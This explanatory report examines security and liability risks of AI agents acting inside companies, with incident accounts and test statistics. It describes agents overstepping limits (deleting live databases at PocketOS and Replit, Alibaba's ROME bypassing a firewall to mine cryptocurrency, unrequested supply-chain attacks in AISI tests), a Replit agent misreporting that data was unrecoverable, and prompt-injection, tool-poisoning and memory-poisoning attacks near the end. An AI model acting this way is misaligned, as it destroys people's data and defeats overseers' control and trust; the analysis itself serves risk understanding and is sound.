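# Security and liability risks of AI agents that carry out work inside companies

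## What changes when AI carries out work instead of suggesting it?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan steps towards a goal and carry them out through other programs. Companies now give agents accounts on their internal systems, which the agents use to change database records, send messages, issue refunds and place orders. This creates both security risks, which concern who can get into a system and what they can do there, and the risk of liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, perform a contract or bear a penalty.

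Until recently, most companies used language models to write things that a person then read. The law review article *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls language models "copilots" that produce content on request, and agents "autopilots" that act for the user with little human oversight. A person can ignore a bad suggestion from a copilot, but an autopilot has already acted by the time anyone looks at its mistake.

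### Agents, tools and permissions

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew up with more than 20 members of the country's legal community, says most definitions include some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. A language model does the planning and acts through tools, which are programs it can call to read or change something, for example by querying a database, sending an email or making a payment. A tool is usually ordinary code that does the same thing every time. The model selects a tool and fills in the details, such as the customer and the amount. The tool runs and returns its result to the model, which selects the next step. This repeats until the task is done or the agent stops to ask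 for help.

To use most tools, an agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder into a system. The agent also has a scope, the set of actions the company has authorised it to take. Credentials and scope often don't match. A login to the payment system may permit refunds of any size while the company's instructions to the agent allow refunds only up to $100. Only the agent's adherence to its instructions then prevents a larger refund. Developers measure this adherence, and it can fall short. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope ...", according to an OpenAI safety executive quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

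"AI coworker" is the industry's name for an agent with a standing role, accounts and permissions inside an organisation. OpenAI (2026) used the term in February to launch Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage agents. HP, Oracle, State Farm and Uber were among the first customers. Frontier connects agents to a company's data warehouses, customer records and internal applications, lets them work with files and run code, and gives each one its own identity with explicit permissions. OpenAI's sales pitch is that agents, like new employees, need onboarding, access to the right systems and boundaries. Salesforce sells an "Agentforce Coworker". *Salesforce Expands Agentforce Coworker* (2026), from a research publisher also called Frontier, reports that Salesforce extended the product in November.

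The word "coworker" slightly overstates what an AI agent is. An employee can lose their job or be ordered by a court to pay damages, but an AI agent has no money and no legal personality. It also isn't an "agent" in the legal sense, a person who consents to act for another and owes them loyalty, as the anonymous position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues.

### The chain of actors

An agent usually involves several organisations, each controlling a different part of it. The table applies IMDA's scheme to a shop whose agent handles refunds, and combines the scheme's platform and system providers in one row.

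| Actor | In the refund example | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Training, safety tests, built-in limits | How others use and instruct the model |
| Tool supplier | The payment service that the agent calls | How the tool works, access controls, rate limits | When the agent calls it, and why |
| Agent provider | The firm that sells the customer-service agent | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval features | The shop's data, and the shop's reliance on the agent |
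| Deployer | The shop | The use case, permissions to read, write or delete, human oversight | Design flaws in what it bought |
| User | The employee who sets the agent its tasks | Instructions, monitoring, approvals | Design flaws, tool outages |
| Third party | Anyone affected who has no contract governing the agent's use | Almost nothing, beyond a complaint or a claim | Everything above |

One company can appear in several rows. OpenAI trains models and also sells agents built on them, and a company that writes its own agent is both provider and deployer. Below, "provider" means a company that supplies the model or the agent product.

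IMDA points out that the model developer can shape the agent's basic behaviour but knows little about where it will be used, while the deployer knows exactly what the agent is for but can barely change the model. The deployer does decide which accounts the agent gets, which greatly affects the size of any loss. The parties in this chain can divide the risk among themselves by contract, but third parties, who took no part in those contracts, generally cannot enforce them.

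### One refund, done twice

Suppose a customer tells the shop that her $60 kettle arrived broken. She also recently bought a $600 coffee machine, which works. The software reads her message, looks up her account and picks the wrong order.

Suppose a shop's software drafts a reply that offers $600 for a kettle. If the software can only draft, an employee corrects the figure before sending the reply, and the shop loses half a minute.

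If the software is an agent with a payment tool, it picks the same wrong order, uses the tool to refund $600, emails the customer to confirm, and marks the case as closed. No component has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The payment system received a properly formed request with a valid credential and paid it. If the shop had authorised the agent to issue refunds of up to $1,000, the agent also stayed within its permissions.

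The model made the same mistake both times, but the second version has no employee to catch it and no delay before it takes effect. A draft sits in a queue, where anyone can delete it at no cost, whereas getting $600 back from a customer takes her cooperation or a dispute with her. Companies can try to restore some of this delay. IMDA gives the example of a firm whose agents purchase goods while people review the purchases once a week; the firm could write a right to cancel within the week into its contracts. This works when the other side agrees to it in advance, but a customer who unexpectedly receives $600 has made no such agreement.

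The loss of the human decision is less visible and probably matters more in law. When an employee sends a payment, she has chosen to make it, and a court can ask what she knew and whether she was careless. With an agent, the last human choice may have come weeks earlier, when a manager switched it on. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes users as delegating "outcomes, not just clicks", meaning that the person states a goal and the software picks the means. IMDA's group thought that when an agent follows its instructions, the law can "look through" it to the person who gave them. When an agent departs from its instructions, it is hard to find any human intention behind the specific act.

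The refund is a made-up example, but companies already sell agents that work this way. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) gives the example of an AI coworker that resolves a customer issue from end to end. It pulls the customer's records, checks the policies, files the update and escalates "only when needed". If the agent itself decides when a case needs a person, an agent that has misread the case may well get that decision wrong too. The agent in the kettle example had no reason to escalate because it had found nothing wrong.

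An AI agent can both suggest work and carry it out in a single run. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a sample agent that researches sales leads, drafts follow-up emails and updates the customer database. The drafts can wait for a salesperson, but the database updates take effect immediately. The deploying company can also require the agent to ask permission before sensitive steps such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. This makes those steps suggestions again, provided the person approving them reads them first.

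An AI agent that misreads a shop's returns policy can repeat the mistake in every case it handles, overnight, until somebody checks. Shops have always let clerks pay out small refunds without a second signature, but clerks tend to make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague at the next desk notices when one of them has misunderstood the policy. A careful agent may well make fewer mistakes overall than a tired clerk.

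### Two illustrative calculations

The figures here are made up to show the arithmetic. They are not measurements of any product.

Take 1,000 refunds, of which the software gets 2% wrong. That makes 20 errors. If a reviewer catches 90% of them, 18 never leave the building and 2 take effect. Without the reviewer, all 20 do:

- with review: 1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.90) = 2
- without review: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

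Removing a reviewer who catches 90% of errors multiplies the harmful errors by ten, even though the software is no worse. The software's error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.2% to make up for her absence. The multiplier depends only on how good the reviewer is. If she catches only half of the 20 errors, 10 get through, and removing her doubles the damage. Defenders of unsupervised agents should therefore challenge the assumption that reviewers catch 90% of errors, and there are decent grounds for doing so.

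The other calculation concerns long tasks. Suppose each step fails 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 steps of a task go right is 0.995 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.78, so the task contains at least one failure about 22% of the time:

1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 0.22

If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of failing, a 10-step task has about a 5% chance of failure and a 100-step task about 39%. To keep the chance of failure at 2% for a 50-step task, each step could fail only about once in 2,500 attempts. An early failure can also spoil the steps that follow. If step 3 opens the wrong customer's file, the agent may complete the remaining 47 steps correctly but for the wrong customer.

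Real agents match this calculation only loosely. OpenAI has released figures for the agents its own researchers use, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success fell as tasks got longer, but much less than it would if failures were independent, as the calculation assumes. In that case, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46% would drop to about 21%. Perhaps agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes, or perhaps researchers hand over long tasks only when these look suitable. Either way, the 22% is better read as a warning about long tasks than as a forecast.

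The same figures show that an average error rate is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail at a particular task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring the training of models, but in only 25% at writing code for the systems that run them. These are research tasks, not refunds, and leaving a task unfinished is often less harmful than finishing it wrongly. A shop that wants to know its agent's error rate will still have to measure it on its own refunds.

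### Why access matters as much as accuracy

The same number of errors by an AI agent can do almost no harm or ruin a company. According to IMDA, the range of tools an agent has usually determines what it can do, and therefore how much harm results if it malfunctions or someone compromises it.

The harm from the 20 wrong refunds depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it can only read records, the errors are 20 wrong summaries. If it can issue refunds but the payment system rejects any above $100, they cost at most $2,000. Now suppose there is no cap, 19 of the errors cost $60 each, and in the last one the agent types an order number into the amount field and pays out $60,000. The total is $61,140. Halving the error rate would still leave an even chance of the $60,000 error, whereas the $100 cap would have prevented it without any improvement in the model. If the agent's credential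 also lets it delete customer records, the worst case is losing those records. Coding agents with that sort of access have already wiped a production database, the live data a business runs on.

This is hard to fix because access is what companies are paying for. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that run around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* says they work best with broad access to a user's data, apps and accounts. An agent that can read a shop's refund policy but cannot pay refunds is of little use to the shop. The permissions that make an agent useful also determine how much damage its worst mistake can do, so a deployer cannot limit that damage without making the agent less useful.

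Providers build in some limits. When a Dot has no task and does research in the background, it can only read and cannot send messages or change content in an app. Changing a password or permanently deleting data requires the user's explicit consent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Most of the evidence on how well agents keep to their limits comes from the companies that sell them. Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf* reports that when OpenAI tested Dots in situations where the agent's authorisation changes partway through a series of tasks, it found some moderate scope violations and no severe ones. These results are mildly reassuring about typical use, but a limited set of tests can easily miss rare, expensive failures.

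Agents are also getting more permissions. OpenAI is previewing specialist Dots, which have defined jobs inside companies and their own identities and credentials. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* lists procurement, invoice processing, customer support and contracting as the areas of early internal testing, all of which involve money or promises to outsiders.

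### When the loss belongs to someone else

The $600 kettle refund is a first-party loss, meaning damage that the deployer itself suffers. The shop can try to recover the money or write it off without involving a court. If the agent had instead emailed the customer's address and order history to a stranger, or refused her a refund she was legally entitled to, someone outside the company would have a complaint. The shop might then owe compensation or face a penalty, and it could no longer settle the matter just by accepting its own loss.

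When an agent acts instead of suggesting, a single mistake can have legal consequences. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for insurance actuaries, Li imagines an agent that writes on behalf of an insurance claims adjuster, misreads a shared inbox, and sends a legally binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. If the agent had only drafted the offer, the adjuster could have corrected the mistake. Once the offer is sent, the wrong person holds it, and the claimant who should have received it may have a grievance against the insurer.

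Li considers it "not in serious dispute" that AI agents are not legal persons anywhere and that their actions are attributed to their owners. The first claim seems right, and IMDA's group agreed with it. The second is too confident, because the fact that an agent can't be liable doesn't guarantee that someone else is. Most of the group expected existing law to cope with many cases, but they could not settle who should bear the loss when every company in the chain has taken sensible precautions and the agent still does something nobody foresaw.

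Whether a company is liable for harm caused by its agent depends heavily on which rule a court applies. Negligence requires proof that the company caused the harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, while strict liability requires no proof of fault. A shop that tested its agent and capped its refunds would therefore have a much stronger defence under negligence than under strict liability.

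Letting an AI agent carry out work instead of suggesting it increases a company's liability only if removing the person makes harm to outsiders more frequent or more severe, or weakens the company's defence when they sue. Many execution errors never create liability, because only the company using the agent loses by them. Suggestions can create liability too, since a company answers for a harmful letter that an employee signed without reading, whoever or whatever drafted it. The earlier arithmetic makes more frequent and more severe harm plausible wherever reviewers were catching errors and the agent has broad access. It can't show whether the company's defence would be weaker, because a company that removed its reviewer may look careless to a court, but an outsider may struggle to prove what went wrong inside the agent.

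## How do agents cause damage when nobody attacks them?

An AI agent can do serious damage during an ordinary task, even when no outsider has tampered with what it reads. The best documented case is the deletion of a company's live database in April 2026, because both the company and the supplier that stored its data published accounts.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Its developers worked with Cursor, a coding tool whose agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI developer Anthropic. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the accident the day after it happened. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your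 database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's version a few days later. Put together, they give this sequence:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software in which developers try out changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it was using didn't fit the system it was trying to reach.
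3. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It nevertheless set about fixing the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage at Railway.
4. The deletion required a token, the kind of credential that programs use. The agent found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
5. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request with the token. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.
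6. The volume contained PocketOS's live database. According to Crane it also contained the backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself.

The details about the staging task and the credential mismatch come only from Crane. Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume without being told to.

As with the mistaken kettle refund, each system did what its makers had built it to do. Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but it gave no such period when a program sent the same request through its API, the interface for software. That difference made some sense when the programs were scripts, since an engineer had decided in advance what each script would delete. An agent makes that choice during the run, and it usually works through the API, so it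 misses the protections that a supplier has built into its website.

Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab answers for Railway that it offers narrower tokens, some limited to a single project or one environment within it, but he concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the widest access. Railway is presumably right about its own product, but a narrower token might not have saved PocketOS. If PocketOS needed the token for the domains of its live service, the token needed access to the live project, which would probably have allowed it to delete the volume too. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, and Abdelwahab mentions permissions that specific only for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

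An AI agent used by PocketOS, a Railway customer, picked up an API token that PocketOS had left in a file. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the customer's "rogue" AI had been "granted a fully permission API token", but a list of the accounts PocketOS had given its agent would not have included that token. What an agent can do in practice depends on every credential it can find, including ones the company has forgotten.

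### When it happened and what PocketOS lost

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane published his post on the Saturday, wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and referred to 23 April as the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page give the same date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Leib's ABC report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), is one day off in calling Sunday the day after the incident.

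PocketOS eventually got its data back, although reports differ on this too. On Saturday, the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. PocketOS restored its service from that backup, so rental firms could log in again, but three months of reservations and new customers were missing. People were arriving to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system also kept billing some newer customers who no longer had a PocketOS account. Crane expected that problem alone to take weeks to fix.

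Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane announced the recovery, and Leib quotes him as saying that Cooper "stepped in fast, got our data restored within 30 minutes". Cooper gave ABC the same figure. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data", and explains that Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Crane's confirmation is good evidence that the data was recovered, because a day earlier he had been publicly urging other customers to reconsider using Railway.

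PocketOS's complete outage was shorter than 30 hours, although OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote the post about the incident roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was already running on the old backup. Crane doesn't give the length of the complete outage. The gap in the data lasted longer, from Friday afternoon until some time on Sunday.

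PocketOS bore some of the loss in staff time and goodwill. The rental firms lost working hours on a Saturday, and drivers with reservations had to wait while somebody looked for proof of their booking. Neither Crane nor Railway estimated the cost of any of this, though Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. The damage could easily have been much worse, because the recovery depended on copies that Crane didn't know about. More than a day after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Once Crane reached the right person, the recovery took half an hour.

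### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. It added, "I violated every principle I was given". Many headlines used the reply, and Crane presents it as the agent's testimony "on the record, in writing".

An employee's admission of a mistake counts as evidence because she can remember what she was thinking. A language model keeps no such memory, so unless it wrote down its reasons at the time, it has to construct an explanation afterwards from the text in front of it. Here that text included the rules, the commands it had run and a question from an unhappy customer. Anyone reading the same log could have produced much the same explanation. Crane was looking for an admission of fault and received a thorough one, and Live Science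 adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce whatever will appease the user.

One detail suggests that the agent's reply was partly a reconstruction after the fact. The agent confessed to breaking a rule against running destructive "git" commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at a cloud provider isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover what the agent had done. A sensible employee would have seen that the rule's purpose applied, and the agent argued this too. But it did so only after the deletion, so its argument doesn't show whether the rule had any influence beforehand.

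The agent's claim that it guessed the deletion would stay within staging is plausible, but it would probably have written the same thing if it had never considered the live database. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because clearer labels would address a wrong belief about staging, while an agent that never considers the question needs something to stop it. Futurism points out more generally that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. The most important facts don't depend on the agent's confession. The deletion request exists, the token existed, and Railway agrees that nobody asked for the deletion.

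### Replit and later deletions

Nine months before the PocketOS accident, an agent gave a false description of its own work. The agent belonged to Replit, a service on which people can build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app on Replit for nine days when the agent deleted the app's database.

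The agent had direct access to live data because Replit then used one database for both testing and the finished app. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything, including eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count. When a database query came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and almost as many company profiles. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried and succeeded.

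Lemkin made the case public in a series of posts. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Within days, Replit announced that it would separate test and live databases. The main facts are therefore well supported, but the agent's statement that it had "panicked" deserves no more weight than the PocketOS confession.

The false statement about recovery could have done more harm than the deletion. According to SaaStr, it nearly prevented the company from getting its data back. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had no basis for its confident answer about whether recovery would work. A company that lets the agent responsible for an accident direct the repair may make a temporary loss permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knows to challenge what the agent tells him.

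Crane stressed that PocketOS had been using the best model on the market, anticipating the objection that it should have bought a better one. Accidents have continued as models have improved. At the end of July 2026, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that an agent running on Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, had mistaken a live environment for a test one. The developer had given the agent unrestricted access, and backups saved only part of the data. If the report is right, some of the data was lost permanently, unlike at PocketOS and Replit.

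Similar damage has been reported outside software companies. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, months of work, shortly before it was due to air. The article says "reportedly", and a single report is much weaker evidence than the matching statements in the PocketOS case.

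### The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, built an experimental coding agent called ROME and described it in *Let It Flow* (2025). During training, ROME practised tasks on Alibaba's cloud servers inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate its actions from everything else. It had access to powerful processors, and the servers could evidently connect to the outside world.

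Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining (using computers to earn digital money). The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that the team first took it for an ordinary break-in and only later traced it to the agent, ROME. The agent had also bypassed the firewall's control of incoming traffic by opening a connection to an outside computer.

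The researchers write that the agent had no instructions to do any of this, and Tom's Hardware reports from the same paper that its tasks didn't require it. Alibaba itself bore the loss, because processing capacity was diverted from the agent's own training. The researchers said this raised costs and created legal and reputational risks, according to The Cryptonomist (2026). They responded by tightening the restrictions and changing the training, as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately replied to Axios' request for comment.

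The researchers had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing failure, and an ordinary firewall caught it, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own account. It is unclear how much the agent mined or whether it earned anything. The incident also happened during training, when developers are still shaping a model's behaviour and expect it to do odd things, so a company that buys a finished agent is in a different position. But its security team would still face the same confusion at first. A team that sees a stolen credential or strange traffic will look for an intruder, and may lose hours before it suspects the company's own agent.

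### Amazon's outages

Amazon and the press disagree about whether AI was to blame for a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, in December 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused the interruption. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and Kiro had chosen to delete the environment and rebuild it.

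Amazon publicly disputed this. It said the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region of mainland China.

In March, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported on an internal briefing that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI.

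The two accounts of the December interruption conflict less than they seem to. An engineer's permissions can be too broad, and an agent working with them can then delete something it should have left alone. Amazon calls this user error because the permissions were a human mistake. By that definition, the PocketOS deletion and most accidents of this type are also user error. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but without Amazon's logs nobody outside the company can tell whether a person would have chosen to delete the environment. The March outages are even less clear, because "AI-assisted" can mean that an AI tool gave advice, that it wrote code, or that an agent acted alone.

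### Why agents overstep

In the deletions at PocketOS and in Antipov's report, an agent acted on the live system although its task, or its explanation afterwards, concerned a test system. Software can easily make this mistake. The volume at Railway was identified by a string of random-looking characters, from which an agent couldn't tell that a business depended on the data. If nothing the agent has read marks a system as live, it has to either look this up or guess, which is faster.

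People, like agents, guess at what an action will affect, but they do it more slowly, and many hesitate before pressing a button marked "delete". Abdelwahab gives people too much credit when he writes that they, unlike agents, understand the difference between a live system and a test copy even if the API handles both alike. Lemkin, for example, admits that it never occurred to him that his test version and his live app shared one database.

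Agents also tend to work around obstacles. At PocketOS, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and treated it like a bug in the code. An employee who is locked out of a system will usually ask a colleague for access, because the restriction may be deliberate. In Replit's case, the agent ran the destructive commands just after a query returned an empty result, which might have been a reason to stop and investigate.

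Developers train agents to be persistent because an agent that gave up at every error message would be useless. *Let It Flow* describes training meant to teach agents, among other abilities, to switch strategies when something blocks the original plan, for example by replacing a component that no longer works. The paper says an agent should also ask questions when information is missing, but no more than it needs to. However, a broken component and a missing permission can both look like an error message, and an agent should work around only the broken component. The paper also warns that when the tests used in training are faulty, an agent can learn to exploit their weaknesses instead of solving the task. This suggests how a habit of getting around obstacles could develop without anyone intending it, though it doesn't explain the mining, which solved no task.

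In each case the agent used access that was available, whether or not the task called for it. Crane's agent took a token meant for web domains. ROME used processors meant for training. Replit's agent needed a database to build an app, but not the power to delete live records during a freeze. Office workers leave a lot of their access unused. An accountant may be able to open the personnel files but never do so, because she knows it would look bad and she could lose her job. Companies rely on this restraint, often without noticing, and grant permissions more loosely than they would if everyone used all of them.

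Written instructions did not stop these agents. PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings, Cursor had its own, and Lemkin had given Replit's agent instructions in capital letters. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", which seems fair. A model considers its instructions along with everything else it has read, and usually follows them, but nothing forces it to. Software that blocks an action is more dependable, although it can fail too. In a December 2025 case cited by Crane, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a critical bug in the feature meant to restrain the agent. That was at least partly an ordinary programming fault, which a company can find and fix more easily than a flaw in a model's judgement.

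### Controlled tests

Accidents show what can happen, but researchers can't choose the conditions or rerun them. In an experiment, they can put an agent in the same situation many times and count how often it oversteps.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs in the summer of 2026. All 19 occurred in just 10 of the runs. An agent that overstepped therefore did so about twice on average, while 112 runs contained nothing of the kind. For a company the number of affected runs is the more useful figure:

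10 / 122 ≈ 8.2%

Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give almost 16% and make the problem look nearly twice as common. The 8.2% is also imprecise because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the result would be consistent with an underlying rate of roughly 4% to 15%.

AISI also compared two OpenAI models in a simulation and reported the results on 28 September 2026. It measured how often each model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other organisations use, in order to reach those organisations. GPT-6 Astra, in a version from before its release, did this in 29.2% of runs and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Both had their safeguards switched off, and no real organisation was at risk. (Real ones have been: in July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during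 an evaluation.)

Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's. Astra, the newer model, may be more willing to leave its scope. Or both models may try about equally often, with Astra succeeding more because it is more capable. The figures count only completed attacks, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference hardly matters to a company that might be attacked, but it is important for predicting how future models will behave. If skill explains the gap, the rate will tend to rise as models improve, unless developers also make them less inclined to try.

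Neither AISI figure concerns the sort of work most employees do. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, comes closer. It has more than 350 tasks in which an agent works with real tools, including a web browser, files, a command line and a messaging system, and deals with several people, some with harmful intentions and others just asking for help. The researchers checked the results with fixed rules, for example by looking at what had happened to the files, and had another language model judge the agent's behaviour along the way.

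Of the five models tested, the best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behaved unsafely on 51.2% of the tasks that exposed an agent to a safety risk, and the worst, OpenAI's o3-mini, on 72.7%. Both models date from early 2025, and companies have much better ones now. The figures also combine agents' mistakes with cases where a user tried to make the agent do harm, which is a different problem from the one at PocketOS. The benchmark is therefore limited evidence of how often today's agents go wrong, but better evidence that office tools give them many opportunities to do so.

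Test results vary widely with the situation. OpenAI's own tests of its Dots agents found no severe scope violations. OpenAI and AISI tested different things, so this result is consistent with AISI's 29.2%. A company that quotes only one of the two results can make agents look either harmless or reckless.

### What incident reports leave out

The public record of agent accidents is patchy and partly wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news and labels its descriptions as AI-generated. Its entry on PocketOS records "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery, and it files the case under real estate, apparently because PocketOS serves "rental" businesses. The entry on ROME, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), opens its explanation of why the case counts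 as an incident with an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. Axios mentioned such a lawsuit in passing at the end of its article on ROME's crypto mining, and the software probably picked it up there.

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, gives the right date for the PocketOS incident, but its copy of the Cybersecurity News article gives the impossible one and ends with the three-month-old backup. News coverage often stops at the worst moment, because a disaster attracts more attention than a repair two days later. Crane's first post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April. Anyone who counts losses from such databases will include some that the owners later reversed.

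First-hand accounts can also be biased. Crane wrote in anger during the crisis, with lawyers already involved. His post quotes a reply from Cooper, then complains that Cooper hasn't personally responded in public. Railway had customers to reassure and a new product called Guardrails to promote. Both accounts are most trustworthy where the writer admits something awkward, as when Railway says that deletions through its API had taken effect immediately and couldn't be undone.

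Most accidents probably never become public. Lemkin and Crane each had an outside supplier to complain about and an audience to complain to. A company whose own agent wipes a database on the company's servers has good reason to restore the backup and keep quiet. Amazon's December interruption became public only because employees talked to a newspaper. Most known cases involve coding agents, perhaps because they are more dangerous, perhaps because companies adopted them earlier, and quite possibly because programmers like to post about their tools. An agent that sends wrong refunds unnoticed for a month is less likely to make the news.

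Incident reports count accidents without counting the tasks that went well. Ten database deletions would be a scandal in 10,000 tasks and a remarkable safety record in a billion. Tests do have a count of both, but researchers choose the tasks so that something can go wrong, and sometimes switch the safeguards off. The chance that an agent causes harm on an ordinary working day depends on three things, which multiply:

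chance of harm per task = (chance that the task offers an opportunity to go wrong) × (chance that the agent takes it) × (chance that nothing stops the action)

Tests mainly measure the second factor. The other two depend on the company. Suppose two companies use the same agent, which oversteps in 30% of the situations that offer the opportunity. The other figures are made up:

- At a company where 1 task in 1,000 offers the opportunity and controls stop 90% of wrong actions, the chance of harm is 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000 tasks.
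- At a company where 1 task in 20 offers it and controls stop half, the chance is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0075, or 750 in 100,000 tasks.

The second company has 250 times as many harmful actions as the first, though both use the same model. A company can't learn from a test score which of the two it resembles. It might be able to tell from its own logs, if they record what its agents tried to do as well as what they completed.

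## How can an outsider misuse a company's agent?

In the comparison of the two companies, luck determined how often a task gave the agent an opportunity to go wrong. An outsider who wants something from a company can create such opportunities on purpose, often just by sending an email.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its input as a single stream of text. For an agent, the stream contains the company's standing instructions, the user's request and everything the agent has read so far, including emails, web pages and tool results. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the company's instructions more weight than a sentence in an email. But this weighting is only a tendency learned in training, and models have no separate channel that carries only real instructions.

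In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows the text as if it were an instruction. Web developers once had a similar problem with visitors who typed database commands into forms. They largely solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Developers can't do the same with a language model, because it has to interpret everything it reads to be useful.

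Attackers can reach an agent through its tools as well as through email. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, includes "tool poisoning" among the threats in its *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). In this attack, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's metadata. An agent reads a description of each tool to work out when to use it, so a company that connects its agent to a stranger's tool also lets the stranger write part of the agent's input.

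Planted text can also outlast the task in which the agent read it. CIANum and CNIL's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note by France's advisory council on AI and its data protection authority, distinguishes an agent's context from its memory. The system deletes the context when a task ends, but the memory carries over to later tasks, and the agent may add to it automatically. Planted text that gets into the memory could affect the agent's work weeks after somebody deletes the email that contained it.

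### The confused deputy

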